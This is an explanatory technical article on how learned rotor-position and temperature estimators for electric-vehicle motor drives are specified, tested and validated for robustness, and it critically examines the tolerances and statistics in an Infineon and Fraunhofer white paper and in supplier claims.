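# Validating the robustness of AI models for automotive motor control before deployment

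## What do learned models do in a vehicle's motor drive?

An electric car's motor drive has three main parts: the motor, an inverter that turns the battery's direct current into alternating current, and a control unit whose software sets the inverter's voltage thousands of times a second. To set the voltage correctly, the software needs quantities that are hard to measure, especially the rotor's angle and internal temperature. Engineers have usually obtained these from a sensor or from equations that describe the motor. Some suppliers now use a learned model, which is fitted to data and is here usually a neural network. Software that estimates a quantity from other measurements, instead of measuring it directly, is called a virtual sensor.

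A wrong estimate inside a motor drive can cause the wrong torque at the wheels or overheat a magnet. Before a learned model goes into a vehicle, developers therefore have to show that it performs acceptably both on normal inputs and on inputs that are slightly off, for example when a current sensor drifts or picks up noise. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the chipmaker Infineon and the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, is the most detailed public account of such an exercise. It describes a neural network that estimates the rotor angle of a test motor. Infineon sells the microcontroller family that the paper recommends for the job, which is one reason to read the paper's claims closely.

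### The motor and its controller

The motor is a permanent-magnet synchronous motor, which S&P Global describes as the type most often used in electric vehicles. Its rotor carries permanent magnets, and its stationary part, the stator, carries three sets of windings, called phases. When the inverter drives three alternating currents through the windings, each a third of a cycle behind the last, they produce a rotating magnetic field, and the rotor turns with it. The torque from a given current depends on where this field points relative to the magnets. In a motor with magnets mounted on the rotor's surface, torque is greatest when the windings' field is at a right angle to the magnets' field.

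Field-oriented control, the standard method for these motors, keeps the current at the chosen angle to the rotor as the rotor spins. The control unit does this by continually repeating a short cycle.

The cycle starts with a measurement of the phase currents $i_a$, $i_b$ and $i_c$. Because the three sum to zero in a balanced motor, two numbers are enough to describe them, and the Clarke transform supplies those two:

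$$i_\alpha = i_a, \qquad i_\beta = \frac{i_a + 2 i_b}{\sqrt{3}}$$

One can picture $(i_\alpha, i_\beta)$ as an arrow on a sheet of paper fixed to the stator. At steady speed the arrow goes round and round, so both numbers are still sine waves, and sine waves are troublesome targets for a simple controller. The Park transform removes the rotation by turning the sheet of paper along with the rotor, through the rotor angle $\theta$:

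$$i_d = i_\alpha \cos\theta + i_\beta \sin\theta, \qquad i_q = -i_\alpha \sin\theta + i_\beta \cos\theta$$

The $d$ component lies along the magnets' field and the $q$ component at a right angle to it, and both are constant at steady speed and load. Two proportional-integral controllers compare $i_d$ and $i_q$ with their targets and compute the voltages $v_d$ and $v_q$ that should remove the error. Each controller corrects in proportion to the present error and to its accumulated sum. The inverse Park transform uses $\theta$ again to convert these voltages to $v_\alpha$ and $v_\beta$ in the stationary frame, and the inverter produces them by switching its transistors on and off in a timed pattern.

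The control cycle thus uses the rotor angle twice, once to transform its inputs and once to transform its outputs. This is the electrical angle, which equals the mechanical angle of the shaft multiplied by the number of pairs of magnetic poles on the rotor. In a motor with eight pole pairs, one turn of the shaft is eight electrical cycles, so a 3-degree error in the shaft angle becomes a 24-degree error in the angle used for the Park transform.

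### Estimating the rotor angle

Most drives get the rotor angle from a sensor on the shaft, such as a resolver, an encoder or a magnetic Hall sensor. The sensor adds cost and takes up space, and it can fail or be slightly misaligned. Engineers have long been able to estimate the angle in software instead, which is known as sensorless control. *Extremum Seeking Control Based Adaptive Compensation of Position Sensor Harmonics* (Dissanayake and Kuruppu, 2026) reports that engineers still prefer a sensor in many applications, because sensorless methods lose accuracy during transients and have trouble starting the motor reliably.

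The trouble at low speed has a physical cause. The motor equations in *Interoperability of Electric Drive Models using HELICS* (2026), a paper on connecting simulations of electric drives, include this one for the $q$-axis current:

$$L_q \frac{di_q}{dt} = v_q - R_s i_q - p\,\omega L_d i_d - p\,\omega \lambda$$

Here $R_s$ is the winding resistance, $L_d$ and $L_q$ are the inductances along the two axes, $p$ is the number of pole pairs, $\omega$ is the shaft speed and $\lambda$ is the magnets' flux through the windings. The last term is the voltage that the moving magnets induce, and it carries the information about the rotor's position. It is proportional to speed, so it vanishes at standstill. Methods that estimate the angle from ordinary currents and voltages therefore suit medium and high speeds, while low-speed methods have to inject an additional high-frequency signal and detect how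 the rotor's shape affects the response.

Conventional estimators also inherit every error in the motor parameters they use. In *Parameter-Robust Sensorless Control of IPMSM Drives With Adaptive Flux Observer*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) attribute these errors to changes in resistance with winding temperature, in magnet flux with temperature and age, and in inductance with load current. They show that if the controller's value of the inductance $L_q$ is wrong by $\Delta L_q$, their type of estimator acquires an angle error of about $\Delta L_q i_q / \lambda$, which rises with load. An engineer can use this formula to predict the error. A neural network trained to do the same job comes with no such formula, so its error has to be found by testing or bounded by some other analysis, and this accounts for much of the work of validation.

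Zine, Makni and colleagues (2017) already considered neural networks for estimating rotor position in the traction drives of electric vehicles, in *Interests and limits of machine learning-based neural networks for rotor position estimation*. *ANN-based position and speed sensorless estimation for BLDC motors* (2024) describes a later design that uses only the motor voltages. It sorts them into twelve numbered steps per electrical cycle, which reduces the effect of noise on training, and the networks learn to map these steps to an angle.

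The network that Scholz and colleagues describe, called the rotor-position model from here on, takes four inputs. Two are the Clarke-transformed currents $i_\alpha$ and $i_\beta$. The other two are voltages in the same frame, which the white paper describes slightly inconsistently. In its system description they are the Clarke-transformed phase voltages, while in its robustness analysis they are the reference voltages that come out of the inverse Park transform. The difference matters a little because the inverter only approximately reproduces the reference voltages that the controller commands, and because those voltages already depend on the previous angle estimate through the inverse Park transform.

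The model's two outputs are the sine and the cosine of the rotor angle. This looks roundabout but is sensible. An angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 once per cycle, and a network fitted to a quantity with a jump in it will tend to be wrong near the jump, whereas sine and cosine pass through that point smoothly. They are also exactly what the Park transform needs. Where the software wants the angle itself, the two-argument arctangent recovers it:

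$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\big(\widehat{\sin\theta},\ \widehat{\cos\theta}\big)$$

The arctangent cancels an error that scales both outputs by the same factor, but an angle error remains if only one output is off.

The rotor-position model works only at higher speeds, so a drive that uses it needs another source for the rotor angle when the car pulls away. Scholz and colleagues evaluated the model on a test motor rated at 6000 revolutions per minute, which they acknowledge does not represent a full automotive system. They expect the method to extend to larger motors with retraining and fresh validation. Even at the test motor's modest rated speed, the shaft turns 3.6 degrees in a tenth of a millisecond, so a late estimate no longer matches the rotor's position.

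Two public software examples on Infineon's AURIX TC4x microcontroller connect such a network to the drive in different ways. In MathWorks' *Accelerate AI Based Software Development on Infineon AURIX TC4x Microcontroller*, an encoder still controls the motor while the network runs alongside and the software compares the two angles, so a bad estimate does no harm. In MathWorks' *Neural Network Based Position Estimation for Field-Oriented Control of PMSM*, from the company's 2026 software release, the user can switch the encoder out and let the network's angle drive the control loop. This network also receives its own previous output as an input, so an error at one step can carry over into the next. Both examples report that the estimated angle "approximately matches" the encoder's, which is reasonable for a tutorial but gives no figure that a safety engineer could use. In a joint Infineon and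 MathWorks demonstration, *Verification and Deployment of AI-Based Virtual Sensors on Infineon AURIX TC4x* (Gecic and Garcia, 2025), a brake attached to the motor produced a wide range of loads for training and verification.

### Estimating temperature

Learned models have come closer to use in road vehicles for estimating temperature than for any other task in the motor drive. Overheating permanently demagnetizes the magnets in the rotor and degrades the insulation of the windings. The rotor spins inside a closed housing, and *Data-Driven Permanent Magnet Temperature Estimation in Synchronous Motors with Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) gives the usual reason for estimating its temperature, which is that measuring it directly was generally neither economical nor technically practical. The control unit uses the estimate to decide when to cut power, which is called derating. An estimate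 that is too low lets the magnets overheat, while one that is too high reduces performance unnecessarily.

Engineers have two established ways to estimate a motor's temperature. They can infer it from an electrical property, such as winding resistance, which rises as the motor warms, or they can model the motor as a small network of heat sources, heat stores and thermal resistances. *Data-driven Thermal Modeling for Electrically Excited Synchronous Motors* (2024) describes both and presents a third method, a model trained on inputs such as speed, torque and current.

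The German supplier ZF sells a product of this third kind called TempAI. ZF declared it ready for series production in July 2025 (*Artificial intelligence, real efficiency*, 2025). By May 2026, Szarowski, writing for ZF, reported that it was in series production and in use in the company's new generation of motors (*Greater Reliability and Efficiency Through AI*, 2026). Its inputs include the oil temperature in the oil pan, the amount of cooling oil and the rotor speed, and it runs on existing control units without additional sensors.

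The performance figures for TempAI come from ZF itself. The company says that TempAI improves forecast accuracy by more than 15 percent and allows up to 6 percent more peak power, and one of its managers says that predictions differ from measured temperatures by only a few degrees. ZF also says that energy consumption falls by 6 to 18 percent. The 2025 release gives that range for dynamic driving, such as on the Nürburgring racetrack, and says it depends on the load. The 2026 article repeats the range without these conditions, which makes it sound like a saving for ordinary driving. Neither text states the model's largest error, describes a test procedure or explains how the model behaves when one of its inputs is faulty.

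*First Sensor to Measure Heat in EV Motors* (2025), from the rival supplier Continental, puts the tolerance of current software estimates at up to 15 °C, against 3 °C for the company's new physical sensor. Manufacturers cover the gap, according to Continental, by adding costly rare earths that make the magnets more heat-resistant. These figures are only a rough guide, because Continental was selling the sensor and its 15 °C describes software estimates in general, not TempAI. ZF's "few degrees" can't be compared with Continental's 3 °C either, because the first is a typical deviation and the second is a tolerance. Tolerance is the figure that matters for safety, because the magnet is damaged by the hottest moment that the estimate misses.

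### Speed, torque and the control command

A drive can compute speed from how fast the rotor angle changes, and the first MathWorks example does this with the network's output. Other researchers train models to predict speed and torque directly; *A Data-Driven Approach for Electric Vehicle Powertrain Modeling* (2025) cites several such studies for electric-vehicle motors.

In a more ambitious use, the learned model replaces one or more of the proportional-integral controllers, and its output is the command to the inverter. Researchers mostly train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions on a real or simulated motor and uses a numerical reward to learn which ones work better. *Reinforcement Learning for Motor Control* (2024), a review, covers learned controllers of current, torque and speed, including work that moved from simulation to a real motor. A later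 review, *Engineering Hybrid Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Next-Generation Electricity Systems* (2026), calls the results promising in simulation and in preliminary experiments, and lists the amount of computation required and the transfer from simulation to hardware as unsolved problems.

Estimators and controllers need different kinds of validation. An estimator's output has a correct value at every instant, which a test bench with a good encoder or a thermocouple can measure. For a controller, many voltages would be acceptable at a given instant, so its choice can be judged only by what the motor does afterwards.

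### From a wrong angle to a wrong torque

The torque of a permanent-magnet motor is

$$T = \tfrac{3}{2}\,p\,\big[\lambda i_q + (L_d - L_q)\, i_d i_q\big]$$

In a surface-magnet motor $L_d$ and $L_q$ are nearly equal, the second term drops out, and the controller normally sets the $d$-axis target to zero and puts all the current on the $q$ axis. Suppose now that the estimated angle is wrong by $\delta$ electrical degrees. The controller still delivers the full commanded current $i_q^*$, but along an axis that is $\delta$ away from the true one. Only the part $i_q^* \cos\delta$ falls on the true $q$ axis, and so, as Dissanayake and Kuruppu write it for a sensor offset,

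$$T = \tfrac{3}{2}\,p\,\lambda\, i_q^* \cos\delta$$

The cosine is very flat near zero, so an error of 3 degrees reduces the torque by about 0.14 percent and an error of 10 degrees by about 1.5 percent. At 90 degrees there is no torque, and beyond that it changes sign, so a command to accelerate brakes the car. If an outer loop is holding the speed, it raises the current as the motor slows, which makes the motor brake harder.

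These small torque losses understate the effect of estimation error in at least two ways. First, the formula treats the error as constant. An error that varies as the rotor turns makes the torque vary too, and Dissanayake and Kuruppu list torque ripple, noise and vibration among the results. Second, the misplaced part of the current, $i_q^* \sin\delta$, is much larger than the lost torque. It is 5 percent of the current at an error of 3 degrees and 17 percent at 10 degrees, and it heats the windings without contributing to the torque.

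The formula also fails for motors with magnets buried inside the rotor, which Zhou and colleagues describe as widely used in transportation. In these motors $L_q$ is larger than $L_d$, and the misplaced current does produce torque, through the second term. Substituting the true current components gives an additional contribution proportional to $\tfrac{1}{2}(L_q - L_d)(i_q^*)^2 \sin 2\delta$, which grows in proportion to $\delta$ for small errors and raises or lowers the torque depending on the direction of the error. For example, if $(L_q - L_d)\, i_q^*$ is half of $\lambda$ for a given motor and load, an error of 3 degrees shifts the torque by about 2.6 percent of the surface-magnet value. This is nearly twenty times the loss from the cosine alone, so an angle error that is acceptable in one motor may be too large in another.

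### What can go wrong, and when to catch it

In a vehicle, the hazards are unintended acceleration, unintended braking and overheating. *Development of ASIL D double rear electric drivetrain* (Palazzetti, 2022), a presentation from the supplier Marelli, lists four safety goals for a sports car drivetrain with a separate motor for each rear wheel: no overheating, no risk of electric shock, no unwanted excess of driving torque and no unwanted excess of generative torque, which slows the car while the motor charges the battery. If something goes wrong, the system has to bring the torque at the wheels close to zero and keep it there until the driver switches the car off.

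ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It also uses an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D, to set how rigorous the development must be. Engineers determine the grade from how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. All four of Marelli's goals carry the highest grade, D.

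A learned temperature model affects the first of those goals, and a rotor-position model affects both torque goals. The network itself does not necessarily have to meet ASIL D. In Palazzetti's design, the software that performs the ordinary control functions has no safety grade. A second, independent layer of software monitors it to ASIL D, and a third checks the processor. A learned model could in principle sit in the first layer. But a monitor that calculates torque from measured currents also needs the rotor angle, and if it takes that angle from the same network, it will repeat the network's errors. This is a design problem for a drive without a position sensor.

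Scholz and colleagues divide the protective measures by when they act. During development, engineers test and analyse the model to establish its robustness, roughly its ability to keep the error within a set limit when its inputs are slightly disturbed. If the model fails, they can still retrain it. On the road, run-time monitors check the model's inputs or outputs and can trigger a fallback, such as a simpler control method or the zero-torque state. The monitors must take over once disturbances exceed what the model has been shown to tolerate.

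## What counts as robust, and how much error is acceptable?

Calling a learned model "robust" means little until someone states which disturbances it must withstand and how much error is acceptable under them. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report on neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", which nobody can test. In the report's more practical chapter on metrics, ISO/IEC reject robustness to inputs unlike the training data as a goal on its own, because the same network could meet it fully or not at all, depending on which inputs the tester picks.

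In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) give the narrower definition that Scholz and colleagues adopt. X is robust to Y if changing Y within a stated range changes X by no more than a stated amount. Each of the definition's four parts has a counterpart in the rotor-position model.

| Part | Meaning | In the rotor-position model |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness target | What should stay stable | The sine and cosine outputs, or the angle computed from them |
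| Robustness modifier | What the tester changes | The network's inputs, which are two currents and two voltages |
| Robustness domain | The range of changes | Input errors that are plausible in normal operation or under a fault |
| Target tolerance | The largest acceptable change in the target | 3 degrees of rotor angle |

Almost any network counts as robust if the engineer narrows the domain or widens the tolerance far enough. Freiesleben and Grote accept that the right domain and tolerance depend on the application, and they rule out a universal domain because every model performs worse under some conditions. In the ISO/IEC workflow, engineers therefore state their goals and metrics before planning tests, and the people affected by the decision can review both.

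Scholz and colleagues do not say whether the tolerance in the table is in electrical degrees, which is the natural reading, or in mechanical degrees of the shaft, which are larger. The error calculation also has to account for angles returning to 0 after 360 degrees. For example, 359 degrees and 1 degree are 2 degrees apart, but a test script that simply subtracts them will report an error of 358 degrees.

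### The formula

Scholz and colleagues write the definition as a formula and add a probability to it:

$$\forall m \in D_M:\quad \Pr\big(d_T(T,\ T|_{do(M)=m}) \le \alpha_T\big) \ge p$$

Here $T$ is the target, the estimated angle, and $M$ is the modifier, the network's inputs. $D_M$ is the robustness domain, and $m$ is any one perturbation in it, such as a current reading 3 percent too high. $T|_{do(M)=m}$ is the network's estimate after the tester has applied that perturbation, $d_T$ is the distance between the estimates with and without it, and $\alpha_T$ is the tolerance. For any perturbation in the domain, the estimate must stay within the tolerance of its undisturbed value with a probability of at least $p$. Scholz and colleagues set $p$ to 0.95, which they describe as an assumption.

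The model has to pass the test for each perturbation separately, so a good result under noise cannot make up for a bad one under an offset. The probability applies within a single test, in which Scholz and colleagues apply one perturbation of one size to the test data and calculate the percentage of samples that stay within 3 degrees.

The *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for cause and effect, and it marks a value that someone has set rather than observed. Suppose an engineer searches the recordings for moments when the current was 5 percent higher than usual. At most of those moments the motor was working harder and the voltages had changed too, so a larger estimation error could come from either the load or the current reading. If the engineer instead multiplies the current values in one recording by 1.05, the load, voltages and true angle stay the same, so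 any change in the estimate comes from the perturbation alone.

The notation is slightly loose. In Pearl's usage, $do(M=m)$ fixes the input at $m$, but in the motor tests $m$ is usually the size of a change, such as a gain factor or a number of time steps. The formula is therefore shorthand for "apply perturbation $m$ to the recorded inputs".

### Robustness and accuracy

The formula compares the disturbed estimate with the undisturbed one and leaves out the true angle. A network that always returned 40 degrees would satisfy it perfectly. Freiesleben and Grote call robustness trivial in this case, because the modifier has no causal influence on the target.

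Accuracy usually means low error on new data of the same kind as the training data, which researchers call generalisation. Freiesleben and Grote treat generalisation as a precondition for robustness. Robustness is relative to the model's behaviour under training conditions, so it is worth analysing only in a model that already works well there. But engineers measure generalisation while conditions stay the same, so a good result doesn't assure them that the model will still work when a sensor starts to drift.

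Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, separate the two properties completely. They score models that forecast sensor readings in industrial systems, such as water treatment plants. For each disturbance they divide the model's loss on clean data by its loss on disturbed data:

$$\mu_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\mu_{\text{disturbed}}}$$

They average this ratio over severities from zero to the worst realistic case, and a result near 1 means the disturbance does little harm. They then multiply the scores for all disturbances, so complete failure under any one brings the product close to zero. They point out that the ratio doesn't measure how good the model was to begin with. For example, sensor drift might raise one hypothetical angle estimator's mean error from 0.5 to 1.5 degrees, a ratio of 0.33, and another's from 4 to 4.4 degrees, a ratio of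 0.91. The second scores as far more robust, but it is the worse choice for a motor because its error is larger with or without the drift.

In a drive, the total error determines the torque. If an estimate is 2 degrees off before the perturbation and the perturbation moves it by another 3, the formula is satisfied even though the angle is up to 5 degrees wrong. Scholz and colleagues, however, report the percentage of samples with a position error below 3 degrees, which ordinarily means the error against the true angle. This test differs from the formula and is more useful. ISO/IEC distinguishes stability, the extent to which an output changes when the input does, from robustness, which concerns performance, and a system can have either without the other. By those definitions, the formula defines stability and the published percentages measure robustness.

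### The four domains

A model that is robust within a stated range will still meet disturbances outside it. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, drew a diagram of four nested regions to show where responsibility passes from the model to the rest of the system. Scholz and colleagues adapted it:

- The nominal domain contains the conditions for which engineers designed the model. It often coincides with the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work safely.
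- The robustness domain adds small disturbances, such as a noisy current reading, under which the model still performs acceptably.
- In the resilience domain the disturbance is too large for the model, but a monitor or a fallback keeps the whole system working.
- In the failure domain the safeguards no longer cope either, and the system may cause a hazard.

In motor control, the boundary between the nominal and robustness domains is unclear because every current sensor has some noise. When Scholz and colleagues refine the ODD from the whole drive down to the network, they include the noise characteristics of the current and voltage sensors, which places ordinary sensor noise in the nominal domain. But they also treat noise of the size typical for such sensors as a perturbation in their robustness tests. To interpret a claim that the model is accurate in its nominal domain, readers therefore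 need to know whether the data already included ordinary sensor noise.

"Robustness domain" also has two meanings. Freiesleben and Grote use it for the range in which someone specifies that the model must cope, whereas Delseny and colleagues use it in their diagram for the range in which the model does cope. The two ranges match only if the model passes every test. If it fails inside the required range, as the rotor-position model can when its inputs have an offset, engineers have to improve the model or let a monitor take over sooner than they had planned.

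### Where the 3 degrees come from

Scholz and colleagues derived the tolerance by working backwards from the motor's speed. They first set two limits for the whole drive, a speed deviation of 2 percent and a persistence of 10 milliseconds, which is the time the test motor's shaft takes to turn once at rated speed. They do not explain how the limits combine, but presumably the speed may leave the 2 percent band for no longer than 10 milliseconds. They then simulated the drive, added a constant bias and Gaussian noise to the angle, and checked how far the speed deviated. Each combination of bias and noise had to reach an acceptability threshold of 99.5 percent to pass.

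At loads between 0.0025 and 0.004 newton-metres, biases from −10 to −5 degrees and noise with a variance below 0.001 passed. Scholz and colleagues then proposed a tolerance of ±3 degrees, which they call conservative. They justify it as a safety margin for errors in the closed loop, where the estimate affects the motor and so the network's later inputs.

The proposal does not follow from the simulation as reported. The proposed range of −3 to +3 degrees does not overlap the simulation's range of −10 to −5 degrees. Taken literally, the simulation showed that sizeable negative errors are acceptable and gave no evidence about positive errors or errors near zero. Scholz and colleagues do not explain the mismatch.

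The values −10 and −5 may be two separate limits, with the drive tolerating a bias down to −10 degrees at one load but only down to −5 at another. A tolerance of 3 degrees would then leave a margin of at least 2 degrees, but only for negative errors. Alternatively, the simulated loop may already have contained a fixed angle offset that a negative bias happened to cancel, in which case an error of +3 degrees might well be unacceptable. The basic torque formula for a surface-magnet motor can't distinguish between these explanations because it gives the same loss for positive and negative errors. A plot of acceptability against bias, from negative through zero to positive values, would show which is correct.

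The noise limit is hard to use because it is given without a unit. If the variance is in radians squared, 0.001 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.8 degrees, and about one sample in ten would be more than 3 degrees off. Noise that was acceptable in the speed simulation would then fail a test requiring 95 percent of samples to lie within 3 degrees. This can happen because random positive and negative errors largely cancel before the rotor's speed can change. The effect of an angle error therefore depends on how long it lasts as well as on its size.

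The loads are very small. At 6000 revolutions per minute, 0.004 newton-metres is about 2.5 watts of mechanical power, while a car's traction motor delivers tens of kilowatts or more. Speed is also a weak criterion for a vehicle, because the hazard is a wrong torque and a heavy car's speed responds to it slowly. At 100 kilometres per hour, an unwanted acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, which would alarm any driver, takes about a tenth of a second to change the speed by 2 percent. Engineers applying the method to a car would have to start from torque limits at the loads of that car's motor, and they could arrive at a figure quite different from 3 degrees.

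### Is 95 percent enough?

Freiesleben and Grote's formula requires the target to stay within the tolerance for every perturbation in the domain, so a single exception breaks robustness. Scholz and colleagues relaxed this requirement by adding a probability, $p$.

There are good reasons to relax strict bounds on a learned model's properties. Delseny and colleagues consider such bounds generally intractable or impractical, and for certain properties they accept guarantees that hold with a probability slightly below 1. They also insist that anyone who uses a probability this way state how to interpret it. Scholz and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.95 or how it relates to the 99.5 percent they required of the simulated drive. The 99.5 percent requirement allows only a tenth as many exceptions as 0.95 does.

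Safety engineers count failures per hour, whereas tests of a learned model measure the share of predictions that are wrong. Delseny and colleagues convert this share into failures per hour by multiplying it by the number of predictions per hour. In their example, a car's recognition system gets one obstacle in a thousand wrong. That amounts to 0.06 failures an hour in the city, where the car meets an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 in the countryside, where it meets one every hour. A motor controller needs a new angle estimate far more often. At an illustrative 10,000 estimates a second, a miss rate of 5 percent means 500 misses a second, or 1.8 million an hour.

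Most of these misses would do no harm on their own. The controller uses each estimate for only a tenth of a millisecond, the inductance of the windings slows the current's response, and the rotor's inertia slows the change in speed. The outcome depends on how the misses are spread over time, which can vary widely for the same 5 percent miss rate.

If the misses were independent of each other, a run of ten in a row would occur about once in 34 years of continuous operation and last only one millisecond. If the network is instead wrong in the same 18-degree sector of every electrical cycle, also 5 percent of the time, the misses come in short bursts at the motor's electrical frequency and can cause torque ripple. If the 500 misses in one second are consecutive, the angle is wrong for 50 milliseconds, or five turns of the shaft at 6000 revolutions per minute.

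Independent errors are the least likely of these patterns, because a sensor that has drifted in one control cycle is still off in the next, and a network that is weak at a certain load will keep making errors for as long as the car holds that load. A percentage taken over a whole dataset can hide these clustered errors. If one-twentieth of the test samples come from the highest load, a model could get all of them wrong and still meet a 95 percent requirement. Requiring 95 percent separately at each combination of speed and load would expose such a model, though it would not reveal bursts of errors within one combination.

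The percentage is an estimate, and ISO/IEC call for a suitable statistical test before a model is judged robust enough. If 955 of 1,000 independent samples lie within the tolerance, the true share is plausibly between about 94 and 97 percent. Consecutive samples from a motor are not independent, so a recording contains less information than the same number of independent samples.

### Limits on the largest error and on duration

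The 95 percent criterion is useful for comparing disturbances during development, because it is easy to compute and shows which ones degrade the model most. As a release condition, it has a serious gap because it does not limit how far off the remaining 5 percent of samples can be. An estimator that is within 1 degree for 95 percent of samples and 120 degrees off for the rest would pass, even though a 120-degree error reverses the torque. ISO/IEC list maximum error alongside root mean square error as a measure for models with continuous outputs, and a rotor-position model needs a limit on its maximum error.

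A fuller criterion would combine three conditions. If $e_k$ is the angle error of the $k$-th estimate, then for every perturbation in the domain:

$$\Pr(|e_k| \le \alpha_T) \ge p$$

$$|e_k| \le \alpha_{\max} \quad \text{for all } k$$

$$|e_k| > \alpha_T \quad \text{for at most } N \text{ estimates in a row}$$

The limit $\alpha_{\max}$ keeps every estimate well away from the angles at which torque collapses or reverses. The limit $N$ prevents a moderate error from lasting long enough to matter. The percentage is still useful alongside them as a measure of ordinary performance.

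The values would have to come from the specific drive. Scholz and colleagues give only one duration, the 10 milliseconds, which equals 100 estimates at the illustrative rate. Setting $N$ to 100 would be a mistake, because their figure limits how long the speed may deviate, and speed lags behind the angle error that disturbs it. To find $N$, engineers could repeat the simulation with bursts of wrong angles of various lengths and sizes, instead of a constant bias or random noise, and record the torque. Counting misses within a short moving window would also be better than counting consecutive misses, because a single good estimate in the middle of a burst would reset a consecutive count.

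A strict limit on the largest error is harder to apply than a percentage, because one faulty reading from the reference encoder would be enough to fail a sound network. Engineers would have to trace every outlier to its cause before discarding it.

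## Does the model work across the motor's normal operating range?

Engineers test the model on undisturbed inputs before adding noise or offsets, because robustness is worth analysing only in a model that already works well. This test has to cover the whole normal operating range, since a trained model can be accurate where it had plenty of training data and badly wrong just outside that region.

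### From the vehicle's limits to the model's inputs

The operational design domain (ODD) defines the motor's normal operating range. In an example from Scholz and colleagues, the sensor-noise constraints on the network derive from torque or speed limits for the whole drive. Each level of the system adds assumptions, which must stay consistent with the level above. Scholz and colleagues recommend a structured, machine-readable ODD, organised by parameter, so that engineers can trace its limits to the training data.

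The vehicle's limits can be converted into electrical limits using the motor equations. For example, if a car has a top speed of 150 kilometres per hour, wheels that roll 2 metres per turn and a 9:1 reduction gear, its motor has to reach 11,250 revolutions per minute. With four pole pairs, the currents then alternate at 750 hertz, and a network that runs 10,000 times a second gets about 13 samples per electrical cycle. If the magnet flux $\lambda$ is 0.05 webers and the magnets sit on the rotor's surface, a torque limit of 90 newton-metres means a current of up to 300 amperes, and the magnets induce about 236 volts at top speed.

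These ranges shift with temperature. If the flux falls by a tenth as the magnets heat up, the same torque needs 333 amperes and the induced voltage drops to 212 volts. Temperature belongs in the ODD because it changes which currents and voltages go with a given angle, even though it is not an input of the rotor-position model.

Coverage has to be checked across combinations of speed and torque, because separate minimum and maximum values do not show which combinations the motor can reach. For example, the 52-kilowatt traction motor at Paderborn University, the source of most published temperature results, can deliver 250 newton-metres and can turn at 6000 revolutions per minute, but not both at once, since that would take 157 kilowatts. At 6000 revolutions per minute, it can deliver only about 83 newton-metres.

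### Do the recordings cover that range?

Kirchgässner, Wallscheid and Böcker (2021) make this check in *Thermal Neural Networks* by plotting how often each combination of speed and torque occurs in their recordings. The recordings come from the Paderborn motor, a German carmaker's prototype. The data's public Kaggle page, *Electric Motor Temperature*, describes 185 hours of recordings in sessions of one to six hours. Most sessions are random walks through the speed-torque plane, which imitate real driving better than constant loads and ramps do.

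The highest torque and speed in a dataset can show whether it leaves out a motor's full power. *Data-driven Thermal Modeling for Electrically Excited Synchronous Motors* uses about seven hours of data from a 190-kilowatt motor whose rotor carries a winding instead of magnets. Torque in the recordings never exceeds 200 newton-metres, and speed never exceeds 8000 revolutions per minute. Together, these maxima would produce only 168 kilowatts, so the motor never reached its full power, where it would heat up most.

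Covering the speed-torque plane is not enough to test a temperature model, because a rotor warms and cools over tens of minutes. The same speed and torque can occur with a cold rotor just after the start or a hot one after a long climb. *Data-driven thermal modeling of a permanent magnet synchronous motor with machine learning* (Kirchgässner, 2024) describes electric driving as long periods of steady load with bursts of high power in between. A test set needs to include those bursts from several starting temperatures, as well as cooling phases. A rotor-position model depends on a much shorter history, and the transients that matter for it are load steps and hard acceleration.

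A practical check is to divide speed, torque and temperature into cells and count the separate sessions that passed through each. Counting samples would mislead because, at two samples a second, 10,000 samples in a cell may come from a single 83-minute stretch on one day at one coolant temperature.

Scholz and colleagues publish no such check for the rotor-position model, and they don't break down its error without disturbances by speed, load or temperature. Their range of normal loads appears narrow. When they evaluate out-of-distribution detectors, they want few alarms at loads up to 0.005 (presumably newton-metres) and an alarm on nearly everything above 0.01.

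### Keeping whole drives out of the training data

Engineers test a model on data that was not used to train it, but with motor recordings it is easy to choose test data that is too similar to the training data. Suppose they pool all samples, shuffle them and set aside a tenth for testing. Neighbouring samples are a fraction of a second apart and have almost identical inputs and temperatures. About 99 percent of the test samples will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, so a flexible model can score well by memorising these neighbours, which would not be available in a car.

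Each session also has peculiarities, such as the room temperature or a slightly shifted sensor, so Kirchgässner and colleagues never let one recording appear in both training and test data. They also keep a "generalization set" of whole profiles, their word for recorded sessions, out of the search for the best network design. The search tried more than 2000 designs, and among so many, one can come first partly by luck. The best design had a mean squared error of 1.9 K² on the profiles used to select it and 2.87 K² on the generalization set. Some of the difference may come from harder profiles, but an engineer who saw only the first figure would have overestimated the model's accuracy.

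The study of the 190-kilowatt motor used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. It does not state whether it kept each drive within a single part, but the results suggest that it shuffled samples across parts. The rotor's mean error was between 1.27 and 1.30 °C in all ten parts, although drives normally differ in difficulty. The stator's largest error was about 16 °C in eight parts and about 7 °C in the other two, as one would expect if samples from a single bad episode of a second or two had been scattered at random over the ten parts.

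The model in that study is a linear regression with 123 inputs, which can't memorise 240,000 samples, so its reported average error is probably about right for those particular drives. It is less clear how well it would do on a new drive. The study plots one complete drive that the model was not trained on, but without separate error figures.

### The 2020 benchmark

In *Data-Driven Permanent Magnet Temperature Estimation in Synchronous Motors with Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), Kirchgässner, Wallscheid and Böcker compared several kinds of model on an earlier, 139-hour version of the Paderborn data. The models estimated the magnet temperature from the coolant and ambient temperatures, voltages, currents and speed. Most of these models have no memory, so the researchers also supplied moving averages of each input over several time spans.

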